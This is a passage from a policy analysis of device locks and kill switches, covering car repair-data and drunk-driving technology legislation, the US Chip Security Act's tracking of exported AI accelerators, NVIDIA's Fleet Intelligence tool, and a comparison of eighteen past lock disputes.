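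Car dealers had opposed the original and accepted the replacement. Their association, NADA, warns in *Oppose the REPAIR Act (H.R. 1566/S. 1379)* that telematics systems connect directly to critical functions such as braking. It also argues that independent garages have no serious problem, because they and other non-dealers already do more than 75 per cent of repairs on out-of-warranty cars. In *Closing Shop*, a campaigners' report, Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly (2026) found that 88 per cent of the mechanics they surveyed had turned away a repair in the past year for lack of software.

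These figures are consistent because the dealers counted completed repairs, while the campaigners counted mechanics who had refused at least one. A mechanic who refused one job in a year counts the same as one who refused a job every week, so the 88 per cent is a poor measure of how much work garages lose. The campaigners' time estimate is more informative. They estimate that about one repair in five needs the manufacturer's software, which typically takes 1.25 hours to get working.

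Congressional leaders might have attached the vehicle bill to a five-year highway bill, but the full House never voted on the latter. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought a vote unlikely in the fewer than 20 working days left after the November elections. Any bill not passed before the new Congress begins in January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Senator Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat who sponsors the fuller version of the vehicle bill in the Senate, offered that version in committee in 2026 and withdrew it.

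### A lock for drunk drivers

Luján also helped create Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which President Biden signed in 2021. The section orders NHTSA to set a safety standard requiring "advanced drunk and impaired driving prevention technology" in new passenger cars. The technology may detect alcohol in the driver's blood or "passively monitor the performance of a driver", and it must "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation" if it detects impairment. "Passively" means that the driver doesn't have to do anything special, such as blow into a tube before starting the car.

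The provision began as the HALT Drunk Driving Act, a separate bill that Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) campaigned for. MADD cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimate that the technology would save more than 10,000 lives a year when fully implemented. MADD (2026) puts drunk-driving deaths at 32 a day, or about 11,700 a year, so saving more than 10,000 would require nearly every car to have technology that seldom fails. The benefit would come slowly because people keep cars for many years.

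Luján's support is partly personal. Luján told a hearing in June 2026 that a drunk driver hit the senator's car head-on in the early 1990s (Roll Call, *Transportation safety technology drawing interest in Congress*, 2026).

Opponents call the technology a kill switch, a label that has since spread to AI chips. The Ron Paul Institute's *US House of Representatives Refuses to Kill the Automobile ‘Kill Switch’ Mandate* (2026) claims that the law "empowers government to remotely disable the vehicles", but the statute calls for a car that stops itself and gives nobody outside the car the power to send a command.

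Still, "kill switch" is a reasonable name for something that prevents a car from moving. The privacy objection is also stronger than the claim about remote control. A camera that watches the driver's eyes could produce a record that an insurer or the police would want. MADD replies that the law does not authorise anyone to collect or share such data, but that does not mean the law forbids it. MADD has offered to work with Congress on privacy protections.

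### The votes to block it

Opponents have mainly tried to deny NHTSA the money to write the rule. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, forced two votes in the full House, and Representative Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican, won one in committee.

| Date | Where | For blocking | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Full House | 201 | 229 | Failed |
| 22 January 2026 | Full House | 164 | 268 | Failed |
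| 3 June 2026 | House Appropriations Committee | 33 | 26 | Adopted |

In 2023, 199 Republicans and two Democrats supported Massie's amendment, according to The Federalist's *House Republicans Help Dems Preserve Kill Switch Mandate* (2023). In 2026, 160 Republicans and four Democrats supported his second amendment, according to Carscoops' *Congress Keeps Car Kill Switch Alive As GOP Splits*, and the number of Republicans voting against rose from 19 to 57. Because the 2026 amendment was attached to a large spending package, some Republicans may have wanted to protect the package more than the mandate. The result still shows little growth in support for the kill-switch campaign among legislators, despite its popularity on social media. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* responded to social media posts warning that a law was about to take effect.

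Cloud's amendment would replace the order to write a rule with permission to study the technology. The spending bill that carries it cleared the committee 34–27, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch'* (2026). As of 1 September, the bill was waiting for a floor vote, and LegiScan's *US HB9170* (2026) showed no action on it since 5 June. Two other Republicans drafted amendments that spring to repeal the section outright, Roy in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27* (2026) and Burlison (2026), but the section remained law. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which will make either approach harder.

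Gluesenkamp Perez, who leads the REPAIR Act with Dunn, co-sponsored Cloud's amendment. Both positions are consistent with the view that the owner should decide who repairs the car and whether it starts. Luján supports both open repair data and the impaired-driving lock. His positions are also consistent, because a drunk driver endangers other people on the road far more than a driver's choice of garage does. Repair campaigners therefore can't assume that their allies in Congress will oppose a lock that protects third parties.

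### How much of the delay was political

The law required a final rule by 15 November 2024. NHTSA missed the deadline, so it had to report to Congress every year on the reasons. It sent the first report in December 2024 and another in February 2026. The law allows an extension if a standard could not meet the ordinary legal requirements for vehicle safety rules.

The kill-switch campaign can explain very little of why NHTSA missed the deadline. The date passed while Biden was still president and a year after the House had rejected Massie's first amendment, so NHTSA had the authority and money to proceed. In an advance notice asking for information before it proposed a rule, the agency listed technical obstacles: the difficulty of telling drunkenness from drowsiness or distraction, the risk of false positives, and the question of what the car should do when it detects a problem. The technology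 was immature, and there were no agreed test procedures.

False positives matter so much because most people who start a car are sober. If a system wrongly blocked one in every 10,000 starts by sober drivers, someone who started a car 1,000 times a year would be stranded about once a decade. Across 100 million such drivers, that would be 10 million wrongful stops a year, including some on the way to a hospital.

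NHTSA gave similar reasons under the Trump administration, and Carscoops (2026) attributes the continuing delay to the fear of stranding sober drivers. CBT News' *Controversial Kill Switch Mandate Lives On* reports that no product on sale meets the law's requirement for passive detection and that the agency has no timeline for a rule. Since officials under both presidents described the same problems, the problems were probably not a pretext.

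Politics may have lengthened the delay since 2025. That September the mandate's sponsors, Dingell and Luján (2025), reminded NHTSA's new administrator, Jonathan Morrison, of a promise to senators to make the rule a priority. The agency has set no date since, but it is also slowing other rules. In November 2026 it proposed giving carmakers two more years, until September 2031, to meet its standard for automatic emergency braking, because the technology had "not progressed as much as expected", according to Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. Safety groups called that delay unnecessary. If NHTSA's current leaders are generally lenient towards carmakers, their leniency would slow the impaired-driving rule even if nobody had called it a kill switch.

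The deadline was therefore missed almost entirely for technical reasons. Politics has probably added to the delay since then, by an unknown amount, but the technical problems alone would have been enough to prevent a rule. The delay has still helped opponents, who have had three chances to block the rule before anyone owned a car with the technology or could credit it with saving a life.

### Two kinds of safety argument

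NHTSA's security objection in Massachusetts was specific, so the state could answer it with a short-range link. The trial court rejected the carmakers' broader claim that no open system could be safe. The security objection had more effect in Congress, where a committee dropped wireless access and asked for a study instead of deciding whether a secure version was possible.

Supporters of the impaired-driving rule have no comparable compromise. A system that only warned drivers would strand no one, but a drunk driver could ignore it, and it would not meet the order to "prevent or limit" driving. The rule's success depends on a sensor accurate enough to justify stopping the car.

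An AI chip would have the same problem if it had to distinguish AI training from other work, since any test that caught most forbidden training would also stop some lawful customers. A chip that only checks a licence avoids this, because a digital signature is either valid or not. NHTSA's worry about commands at scale also applies to chips. Anyone able to switch off thousands of accelerators over a network would be an attractive target for attackers, which is a reason to prefer permits that an operator loads on site.

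## AI chips: location tracking and the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which is meant to catch AI accelerators that smugglers divert to China, is the on-chip proposal closest to becoming law in the United States. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in May 2025. His version called for a location check on every exported chip and a study of ways to alter smuggled ones. The House sponsors then rewrote it so that inspections could replace a signal from the chip. As of 4 December 2026, congressional leaders were ready to put a version into the annual defence bill but had not published the text.

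### The bill of May 2025

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips, and on computers containing them, before companies exported them or passed them on abroad. Companies with an export licence would also have had to report any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, that the wrong customer had it, or that somebody had tampered with it.

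Cotton's bill would have required the Commerce and Defense Departments to spend the first year studying additional mechanisms, including ways to verify a chip's workload and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. If the Secretary of Commerce judged any of these appropriate, exported chips would have had to include them within two more years. The requirements could therefore have expanded from location reporting to a way of disabling chips without another vote in Congress.

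In *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington policy group, warned that the study could lead to a kill switch and named RAND's plan for offline licensing as one that officials might adopt.

According to the preamble of Cotton's bill, better tracking might let the United States relax its export controls and send its partners larger shipments with less paperwork. A foreign cloud company that wanted American accelerators might willingly accept a location check in return, whereas Deere's locks gave farmers no comparable benefit.

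A week later Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a nearly identical bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Its other sponsors were three Republicans and four Democrats.

### China's complaint about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, an AI chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The Trump administration had allowed H20 sales to resume weeks earlier. According to CSIS, Chinese officials cited claims by American experts that the chips could track their users or be disabled remotely.

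Cotton's bill was then less than three months old, and no American law required such features. A proposal to put trackers in future chips is not evidence that existing chips contain them. But Chinese customers could not easily rule out trackers in existing chips, because NVIDIA uses its keys to control which firmware its chips will load.

NVIDIA denied that the H20 had any backdoor. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a broader statement that the company's GPUs did not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. Reber accepted optional software that the user controls, such as phone-finding features, but rejected any control that the user can't remove.

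User-control campaigners draw the same distinction with more justification than NVIDIA, whose own firmware lock already keeps owners from running software the company has not signed. NVIDIA objected to a government holding a key, which could drive away foreign customers.

### The industry's opposition and the committee vote

In August 2025, Huizenga proposed adding the bill to that year's defence act through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, but Congress passed the act without it. The bill did not advance again until March 2026.

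That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. *Action Alert* (2026), from the Washington campaign group FDD Action, urged committee members to support the bill as a bipartisan national-security measure.

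In the week before the House Foreign Affairs Committee considered the Chip Security Act, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the case had given the bill new urgency. The committee approved it on 26 March 2026, by voice vote according to Bloomberg and by 42–0 according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Neither article mentions a member who spoke against it.

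The trade association lost the vote, but chipmakers had probably already won much of what they wanted in the bill's text. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga said the bill had benefited from technical assistance from the administration and from "industry feedback", but he did not say which clauses had changed as a result.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would cost the government $12 million through 2031, enough to pay about ten extra staff. The estimate excludes what chipmakers would spend on the mechanisms, because the office does not count export licence conditions as a mandate on business.

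### The two texts, clause by clause

Most of the changes date from the summer of 2025. A marked-up House draft of 15 July, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), already doubled the first deadline and allowed inspections. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version the committee passed and compares it with Cotton's. Huizenga revised the text again in June 2026 for the next defence bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

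| Clause | Cotton's bill, May 2025 | House committee, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the basic requirement | 180 days | One year | One year, following a Commerce study due after 210 days |
| What the mechanism must establish | The chip's location | That nobody has illegally diverted the chip | The same as in March |
| Accepted methods | Any feasible form of location verification | Audits, signed assurances, signals from the chip, or others that Commerce accepts | The same as in March |
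| Reports of diversion or tampering | Commerce "shall" require them within 180 days | "Shall", within one year | "May" |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years | Due after two years, then yearly for three years |
| Requiring the stronger mechanisms | "Shall", if the Secretary finds them appropriate | "May" | "May" |

The list of accepted methods matters most to chip owners. Commerce could require a company to let auditors periodically count the chips at the approved site. It could accept a signed assurance from an American company that it still controls the chips and can account for all of them. Or it could require a "ping", the timed exchange with a trusted server described earlier. Commerce chooses the method, and the June text lets it vary the method by region and company.

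Auditors can count chips without a key inside them and without leaving anything in the device that the owner can't change. If Commerce chose audits for a foreign cloud company, the company would need no lock to comply, but it would have to let inspectors into its building. Audits also cover chips in crates, which a ping can't reach. Their weakness, as Rehman points out, is that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. A dishonest operator who knew about a visit in advance could move the evidence, which is why nuclear inspectors also make surprise visits.

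The change from "shall" to "may" affects the stronger mechanisms. Under Cotton's bill, a Secretary who found a mechanism appropriate would have to impose it within about three years of the bill becoming law. The committee's text extends that period to about four years and lets the Secretary decide not to act at all. An optional power is weaker than a firm order, and even a firm order does not guarantee a rule, as the overdue impaired-driving standard for cars showed.

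Rehman attributes the extended deadlines to industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, but presents this as an assumption. Huizenga's remark about industry feedback makes it plausible. The administration's technical advice may also have contributed, because the Commerce Department would have to write the rules.

The reporting duty briefly became stricter. Cotton's bill required a company to report only when it had credible information that something was wrong. The committee's version required a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still where it should be, after a reasonable time for repairs. Three months later, Huizenga's amendment let Commerce decide whether to require reports.

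### The limits that Huizenga added

The House draft of July 2025 included a clause on kill switches, and the June 2026 amendment kept it. Under the clause, nothing in the act may be read as directing the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The draft came about two weeks before China summoned NVIDIA, so the H20 dispute did not prompt the clause.

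The clause states only that Congress is not ordering features that disable a chip without due process, although CSIS described the bill as prohibiting them. Another line leaves the Secretary's existing export powers intact, so a later Secretary might still try to require an off-switch as a condition of a licence. Huizenga's amendment dropped workload verification and altering smuggled chips from the list of methods to study, but it kept "any other method" that the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use.

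Several more limits would reduce the number of people with a reason to object:

- No requirement would apply to chips inside the United States.
- The act would cover only products designed or sold for data centres.
- Commerce would not be under orders to require a location check that needed physical changes to the hardware.
- The Secretary could waive any requirement, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if the mechanisms put American companies at an undue disadvantage, conflicted with national security, and other export powers could not deal with the competition from foreign chips.

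That waiver writes into statute the computer industry's argument against the Clipper chip, that customers would buy foreign products instead. Because chips used in the United States are exempt, an American company with a data centre in Ohio would notice nothing. The owners who would have to accept the checks are mostly foreign companies, whose complaints carry less weight in Congress than those of Iowa farmers.

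The June text would require an American company that vouches for its chips to certify that it keeps secure control of their operation, disposal and repair. The July 2025 draft mentioned only control and operation. A note in brackets after "repair" refers to repairs that the company does itself or directly supervises. This may mean that the certification does not cover other repairs, in which case an independent workshop could still do them. A cautious Commerce Department might instead read it as requiring the company to supervise every repair, since a workshop is an obvious place to swap or steal a chip. If the act passes with this phrase, independent repairers of data-centre equipment will have a direct interest in how Commerce interprets it.

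Commerce may also keep a register of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user. Cotton's bill already allowed this but required only licence holders to supply the information. Huizenga's amendment extended that requirement to almost any company involved in making, selling or guarding the chips. Rehman would make the register compulsory, because it could later help to verify an international treaty on AI. The US government would also learn a good deal about friendly countries' computing capacity from a complete register, which may be why the text calls for Commerce to be flexible where a country has its own data-privacy laws.

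### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced that it was building its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. A customer installs a small program, called an agent, on its servers. The agent collects readings from each GPU, such as power use, temperature and errors, and sends them to an online dashboard where the customer can see all its chips by site. NVIDIA said it would publish the agent's source code so customers could check what it sends.

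Because the dashboard groups chips by data centre, it can also show which country they are in. According to Newsroom America, NVIDIA confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA made its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for foreign "neoclouds", cloud companies that rent out AI chips. The tool is for use in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. It covered more than 100,000 GPUs by that date, a small share of the total, since NVIDIA sells millions of data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

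NVIDIA announced its new export compliance programme a day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to appear before Congress (ABC News, *Nvidia announces new measures on national security, export control compliance*, 2026). Legislators wanted to ask about reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the programme was a change from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls.

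The published source code addresses the fear of a hidden backdoor, because customers can read exactly what the agent does. It does not help a neocloud that would prefer to send no data. In August 2025 Reber defended software that the user chooses and controls, which no longer describes Fleet Intelligence for these customers. NVIDIA has not contradicted its promise about kill switches, since the tool cannot turn a chip off. Neoclouds depend on NVIDIA for their main product, so they had little bargaining power even before any law required tracking.

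NVIDIA may also have hoped to influence the law. If Commerce has to choose among audits, assurances and pings, it could easily choose a tool that already runs on 100,000 chips, which would leave NVIDIA in charge of the system. Deere signed its 2023 memorandum with the Farm Bureau under similar pressure from right-to-repair bills.

### Foster's account

In November 2026 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and an original sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA had privately called the tracking measures feasible. He said the company's representatives never put this in writing, but their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, according to Newsroom America.

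Foster had an interest in making the industry's objections look insincere, and no second witness has backed his account. Still, it fits the other evidence, since Avellar and Grunewald had already described an early prototype and a low cost, and NVIDIA's dashboard already showed customers where their chips were. The trade association's doubts may also have been sincere. A location check that works for cooperative customers is much easier to build than one that defeats a well-funded smuggler, and the association could reasonably call the harder version untested.

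Foster's account is more useful as evidence of why chipmakers resisted. CSIS had concluded in 2025 that their main worry was not the engineering cost but the effect on customers abroad, who might come to see American chips as instruments of American regulation. The companies could not easily say this in public without seeming to put sales ahead of national security, whereas "potentially infeasible" sounded like a neutral engineering opinion. (Foster wants to go further and plans a bill to require licences for operating advanced GPUs.)

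### The defence bill

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act every year for more than half a century, so legislators try to attach measures that might never get their own vote. In July 2026 supporters moved to include the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports in the next defence act. The Chinese government denounced the plan at once, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

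The two companion bills would restrict sales directly. The AI Overwatch Act would bar NVIDIA and its rivals from selling Blackwell-generation chips to China for at least 18 months. Those chips are one step above the most advanced chip that Washington still allows there case by case. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. A longer ban on sales gives smugglers more to gain, which strengthens the argument for tracking chips.

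By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Leaders of the two chambers then had to agree on one text. On 3 December Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, citing Politico).

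*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three measures, and Bloomberg expected the package to appear within days. On 4 December, the text was still unpublished and neither chamber had voted on it. Faisal describes the tracking measure as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that counting chips was still allowed as an alternative to a location signal.

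Attaching the bill to the defence act also changed who had to be persuaded. In 2025 NVIDIA lobbied, with White House support, to remove a related measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence act. At a hearing on 3 December 2026 the measure's sponsor, Republican Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, accused the company of spending $5 million to fight it and asked Huang why NVIDIA now seemed to be in favour. At the same hearing, Huang admitted that smugglers were getting computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

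Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backs all three measures and told the hearing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". She had also criticised Deere's agreement with the Farm Bureau and supported her state's law on car data. Like Senator Luján in the disputes over cars, she evidently sees no conflict between letting owners repair their machines and tracking machines that could endanger other people.

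### The trade and security objections

The Chinese government, the Semiconductor Industry Association, trade analysts and a cybersecurity policy group all opposed or criticised the bill. Individual chipmakers were more careful. CSIS noted in 2025 that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel had neither openly opposed the bill nor endorsed it. Most of the detailed objections came from analysts at CSIS and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, and the later texts dealt with some of them:

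- Major changes to a chip take two to three years to design and test, so a six-month deadline was unrealistic. Huizenga doubled the deadline and did not require any changes to the hardware.
- Many data centres have no outside connection, and large cloud companies leave some of their chips unused, so a missing signal does not prove smuggling. Audits and signed assurances avoid this problem.
- Operators could fake a location by rerouting traffic or adding delays. Adding delay gains a smuggler little, as O'Gara and colleagues explained. A government that controls its own networks would be harder to outwit.
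- A chip's location does not show who is using it. A chip in Singapore might be working for an American university or, over the internet, for a Chinese military contractor. No version of the Chip Security Act solves this, which is why the AI Overwatch Act also covers remote use.
- A chip that contacts a server gives attackers another way in, and American hospitals and armed forces use the same models. Huizenga's text tells Commerce to give priority to reducing such risks in any stronger mechanism, but only experience will show whether it can.

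CSIS also wanted NIST to review whether the technology worked before Congress required it. Huizenga's amendment partly met this request by requiring a study before the rules, but it assigned the study to the Commerce Department, which would also write the rules.

The analysts preferred better enforcement by people instead. CSIS recommended more staff for the Bureau of Industry and Security, more agents abroad, and faster approval for customers who volunteered to verify their chips. These measures are sensible, but they could be combined with a location check, which would provide investigators with a list of chips that have stopped responding, giving them a much better place to start.

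### Vipra's argument from ownership

Jai Vipra, a researcher at the Brazilian law school FGV Direito Rio, is the only critic in this dispute who argues mainly from the rights of owners. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, which Vipra wrote about a year before the bill existed, classes such controls with digital rights management and groups resistance to them with the movements for open hardware and the right to repair. Vipra objects most to temporary licences, which would let a chip's maker or a government decide how customers used the chip after they had paid for it.

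Vipra argues that governments tend to extend a power beyond its original purpose, as some police forces did when they introduced facial recognition to find missing children and then used it for mass surveillance. A government able to monitor and stop computing could turn that power against work it found inconvenient, or use it to favour certain companies. Vipra also argues that restrictions on how customers may train AI models would protect the few firms that already dominate the market, and that other countries could never be sure that the United States was not keeping unmonitored chips for itself.

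Vipra adds that the controls would probably be self-defeating. If advanced AI is as valuable as supporters of the controls believe, China has a strong incentive to build its own chips, and India and the European Union are already investing in RISC-V, an open design for the interface between a chip and its software. The controls would then fail to restrict China, their main target, while governments and chipmakers kept their new power over everyone else.

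Supporters of the Chip Security Act have not answered Vipra directly, but their general arguments, as CSIS summarises them, address some of these points. They say that a location check gives investigators leads and makes smuggling through shell companies more expensive, without slowing the chip or collecting its user's data. They also compare it to the checks that companies run on their own networks, but the comparison is poor because an employer owns the laptops it checks.

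The reply about performance and data is stronger, because a foreign company subject to a location check can still train any model it likes. Vipra's objection to licences therefore applies much less to the bill than to the offline licensing that RAND and others have proposed. The evidence on the danger that powers will grow is mixed so far. Cotton's original text would have let officials add workload checks and a way to alter chips without a new vote, the kind of growth Vipra feared. The House then narrowed the bill at each stage. But NVIDIA made Fleet Intelligence mandatory after only a year as an option, before any law required it.

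One earlier GPU lock did restrict what owners could do with their chips. In February 2021 NVIDIA announced that its new GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers, would mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum at about half its normal speed. Miners were buying up scarce cards, and NVIDIA wanted them to buy a separate product line instead. Its software recognised the mining calculation and slowed it down. NVIDIA later applied the limit to other new cards, but not to cards people already owned. The limit lost its purpose in September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using mining, and NVIDIA removed it with a software update the next month. The limiter shows that a chipmaker can slow one kind of lawful computing on hardware it has sold. It is weaker evidence that a chip could recognise AI training, which takes many more forms than one fixed calculation.

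Vipra doubts that programmers could resist hardware controls as they have resisted other restrictions. Volunteers can write new firmware for a router, but designing and making an advanced chip takes enormous amounts of money and closely guarded knowledge. Vipra therefore argues that policymakers and civil society have to stop the controls before manufacturers build them into chips.

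## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Eighteen disputes over device locks, from the Clipper chip to the 2026 laws that require 3D printers to block gun parts, ended in one of four ways. A lock counts as defeated if its backers gave it up or a court struck it down, and as reshaped if it survived in a narrower form or with a workaround. It counts as delayed if a rule exists but does not yet bind anyone, and as kept if it still restricts owners largely as its backers intended.

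| Case | Purpose of the lock | Owners affected | Key holder | Who objected | Who decided | Outcome | Surviving design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip, 1993 | Police wiretaps | Buyers of secure phones | Two US agencies | Broad: computer firms, cryptographers, privacy groups | White House | Defeated | None |
| Intel serial number, 1999 | Identify PCs online | PC buyers | None; Intel set the number | Narrow: privacy groups | Intel | Defeated | Off by default, then removed |
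| Palladium, 2002 | Protect data, enforce sellers' terms | PC owners | The PC's security chip | Narrow: digital-rights groups, some academics | Microsoft | Reshaped | Disk encryption |
| Broadcast flag, 2003 | Stop copying of TV programmes | Buyers of TVs and tuner cards | Makers of approved technology | Medium: libraries, consumer and digital-rights groups | Appeals court | Defeated | None |
| TiVo, 2007 | Reject altered software | Recorder owners | TiVo | Narrow: free-software movement | TiVo | Kept | Full lock |
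| Secure Boot, 2011 | Keep out malicious start-up software | PC owners | Microsoft and PC makers | Narrow: free-software movement | Microsoft | Reshaped | Owner can usually turn it off |
| Wi-Fi routers, 2014 | Protect weather radar | Router owners | Router makers | Medium: hobbyists, engineers, digital-rights groups | FCC | Reshaped | Lock on the radio only |
| EU radio software clause, 2014 | Keep radios within limits | Owners of radio equipment | Manufacturers | Narrow: free-software groups | European Commission | Delayed | None yet |
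| Car data in Massachusetts, 2020 | Keep hackers out; makers also gain repair work | Car owners and garages | Carmakers | Broad: garages, nearly three-quarters of voters | Federal courts | Kept so far | Makers alone have remote access |
| Impaired-driving rule, 2021 | Stop drunk drivers | Buyers of new cars | None; a sensor would decide | Medium: mostly House Republicans | NHTSA | Delayed | None yet |
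| Web Environment Integrity, 2023 | Detect fraud and bots | Browser users | Attesters such as Google | Medium: rival browser makers, open-web advocates | Google | Defeated | Narrower check inside Android apps |
| Play Integrity | Detect tampered phones | Android owners | Google | Narrow: makers of modified systems | Google | Kept | Full check |
| Android developer registration, 2025 | Stop malicious apps | Android owners | Google | Medium: F-Droid, digital-rights groups | Google | Reshaped | Waiver after a day's wait |
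| John Deere, to 2026 | Reserve repairs for dealers; Deere cited safety | Farmers | Deere | Broad: farmers, mechanics, consumer groups, both parties | FTC and five states | Reshaped | Repair tools for owners, firmware still locked |
| Diesel power cuts, to 2026 | Cleaner air | Truck and farm-machine owners | Engine makers | Broad: farmers, truckers, engine makers | EPA | Reshaped | Longer grace periods; removal proposed |
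| Phone parts pairing, 2024 | Apple cited security | Phone owners | Phone makers | Broad: repair shops, consumer groups | State legislatures | Reshaped | Pairing without loss of function in three states |
| Chip Security Act, 2025 | Catch smuggled AI chips | Mostly foreign data centres | Chipmakers | Medium: chip trade group, policy analysts, China | Congress | Reshaped, pending | Audits, assurances or location checks |
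| 3D printers, 2026 | Stop homemade guns | Printer owners | Not settled | Medium: digital-rights groups, gun-rights groups | Two state legislatures | Delayed | Check on print files, 2029 at the earliest in New York |

Some of these labels are debatable. "Reshaped" covers both Microsoft abandoning most of Palladium and Google reluctantly granting a waiver for Android apps. In Massachusetts the delay has helped keep the lock in place, because carmakers have been fighting the law to open it ever since voters passed it.

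### Four explanations

The number of people a lock annoys only partly explains whether it fails. It fits Android, where Google softened the registration rule, which affects anyone who installs apps from outside its store, but not Play Integrity, which affects only the few people who replace the phone's operating system. It does not fit Clipper, which failed although hardly anybody owned one, or the Pentium III, which faced a boycott before it went on sale. Farmers are also few compared with phone owners, yet they won a ten-year federal order with regular reports, while phone owners won state laws that no attorney general seems to have enforced. The size of each owner's loss explains this difference better. A farmer can lose part of a crop when a combine harvester stops, whereas a phone with an unapproved screen lost its automatic colour adjustment.

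Timing also explains the outcomes better than the number of opponents does. All four defeated locks were dropped before many people depended on a product that contained them. A company or agency gives up little when it drops a feature that nobody uses yet. Opponents of locks already in wide use, such as Deere's and Apple's, won changes at most. The diesel power cut will be the first exception if EPA finishes its rule. Early protest did not guarantee that a lock would be dropped, since campaigners against Secure Boot started before the first Windows 8 PCs came out and got only an off switch.

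A second possible explanation, that locks protecting the public last longer than locks protecting a manufacturer's sales, does not fit the cases. Seven of the 18 locks had a mainly public purpose: Clipper, the router rule, the European radio clause, the diesel power cut, the impaired-driving rule, the Chip Security Act and the 3D-printer laws. Clipper failed, three are not yet in force, and officials or legislators narrowed the other three. The table lists TiVo's lock, which did nothing for the public, as kept. A lock's purpose does help predict who will oppose it. Senators Warren and Luján backed open repair and also backed locks or tracking that would protect other people, so a public purpose can split a coalition that would be united against Deere.

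A compulsory lock needs sound legal authority, but that authority is not enough to keep it in place. Lack of authority was decisive once, when the appeals court struck down the broadcast flag. The router rule is also consistent with this need, since the FCC clearly had power over radio interference and its lock on the radio survived. The diesel power cut and the impaired-driving rule both rested on statutes, yet officials weakened the first and never finished the second. In seven of the cases, a company made the decision alone and needed no legal authority.

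The remaining explanation is that a lock fails if customers can buy something similar without it. Clipper fits best, because buyers could choose among hundreds of other encryption products or keep their old phones. Intel's customers could have bought AMD's processors. Play Integrity also fits, since its lock stayed and people whose banks require the check have no equivalent app. But TiVo kept its lock even though people who disliked it could buy another recorder, because few of its customers cared. Deere also held out until the FTC sued, although farmers were buying older tractors to avoid its software. Web Environment Integrity fits worst. Chrome's dominance would have left most people little choice, yet Google withdrew the proposal within months, perhaps because rival browser makers objected and Google had invested little in it.

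The availability of substitutes seems to affect where a dispute takes place more than how it ends. If customers can leave, protest and lost sales may be enough, as they were against Clipper and Intel. If they can't, opponents need a court, a regulator or a legislature. The farmers were able to use antitrust law, but GrapheneOS users have so far found no similar recourse.

### What each compromise cost the lock

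Six kinds of compromise recur. They differ greatly in how much of the lock's purpose they sacrificed.

| Compromise | Where it appeared | Cost to the lock's purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Off by default | Intel's serial number | Nearly total, since online shops could not rely on a number that most PCs would not send |
| Owner can disable it | Secure Boot on PCs; Android's day-long procedure | Small against intruders and scammers; total against an owner who wants to avoid the lock |
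| Lock only the regulated function | Wi-Fi routers | Almost none, because the rule concerned only the radio |
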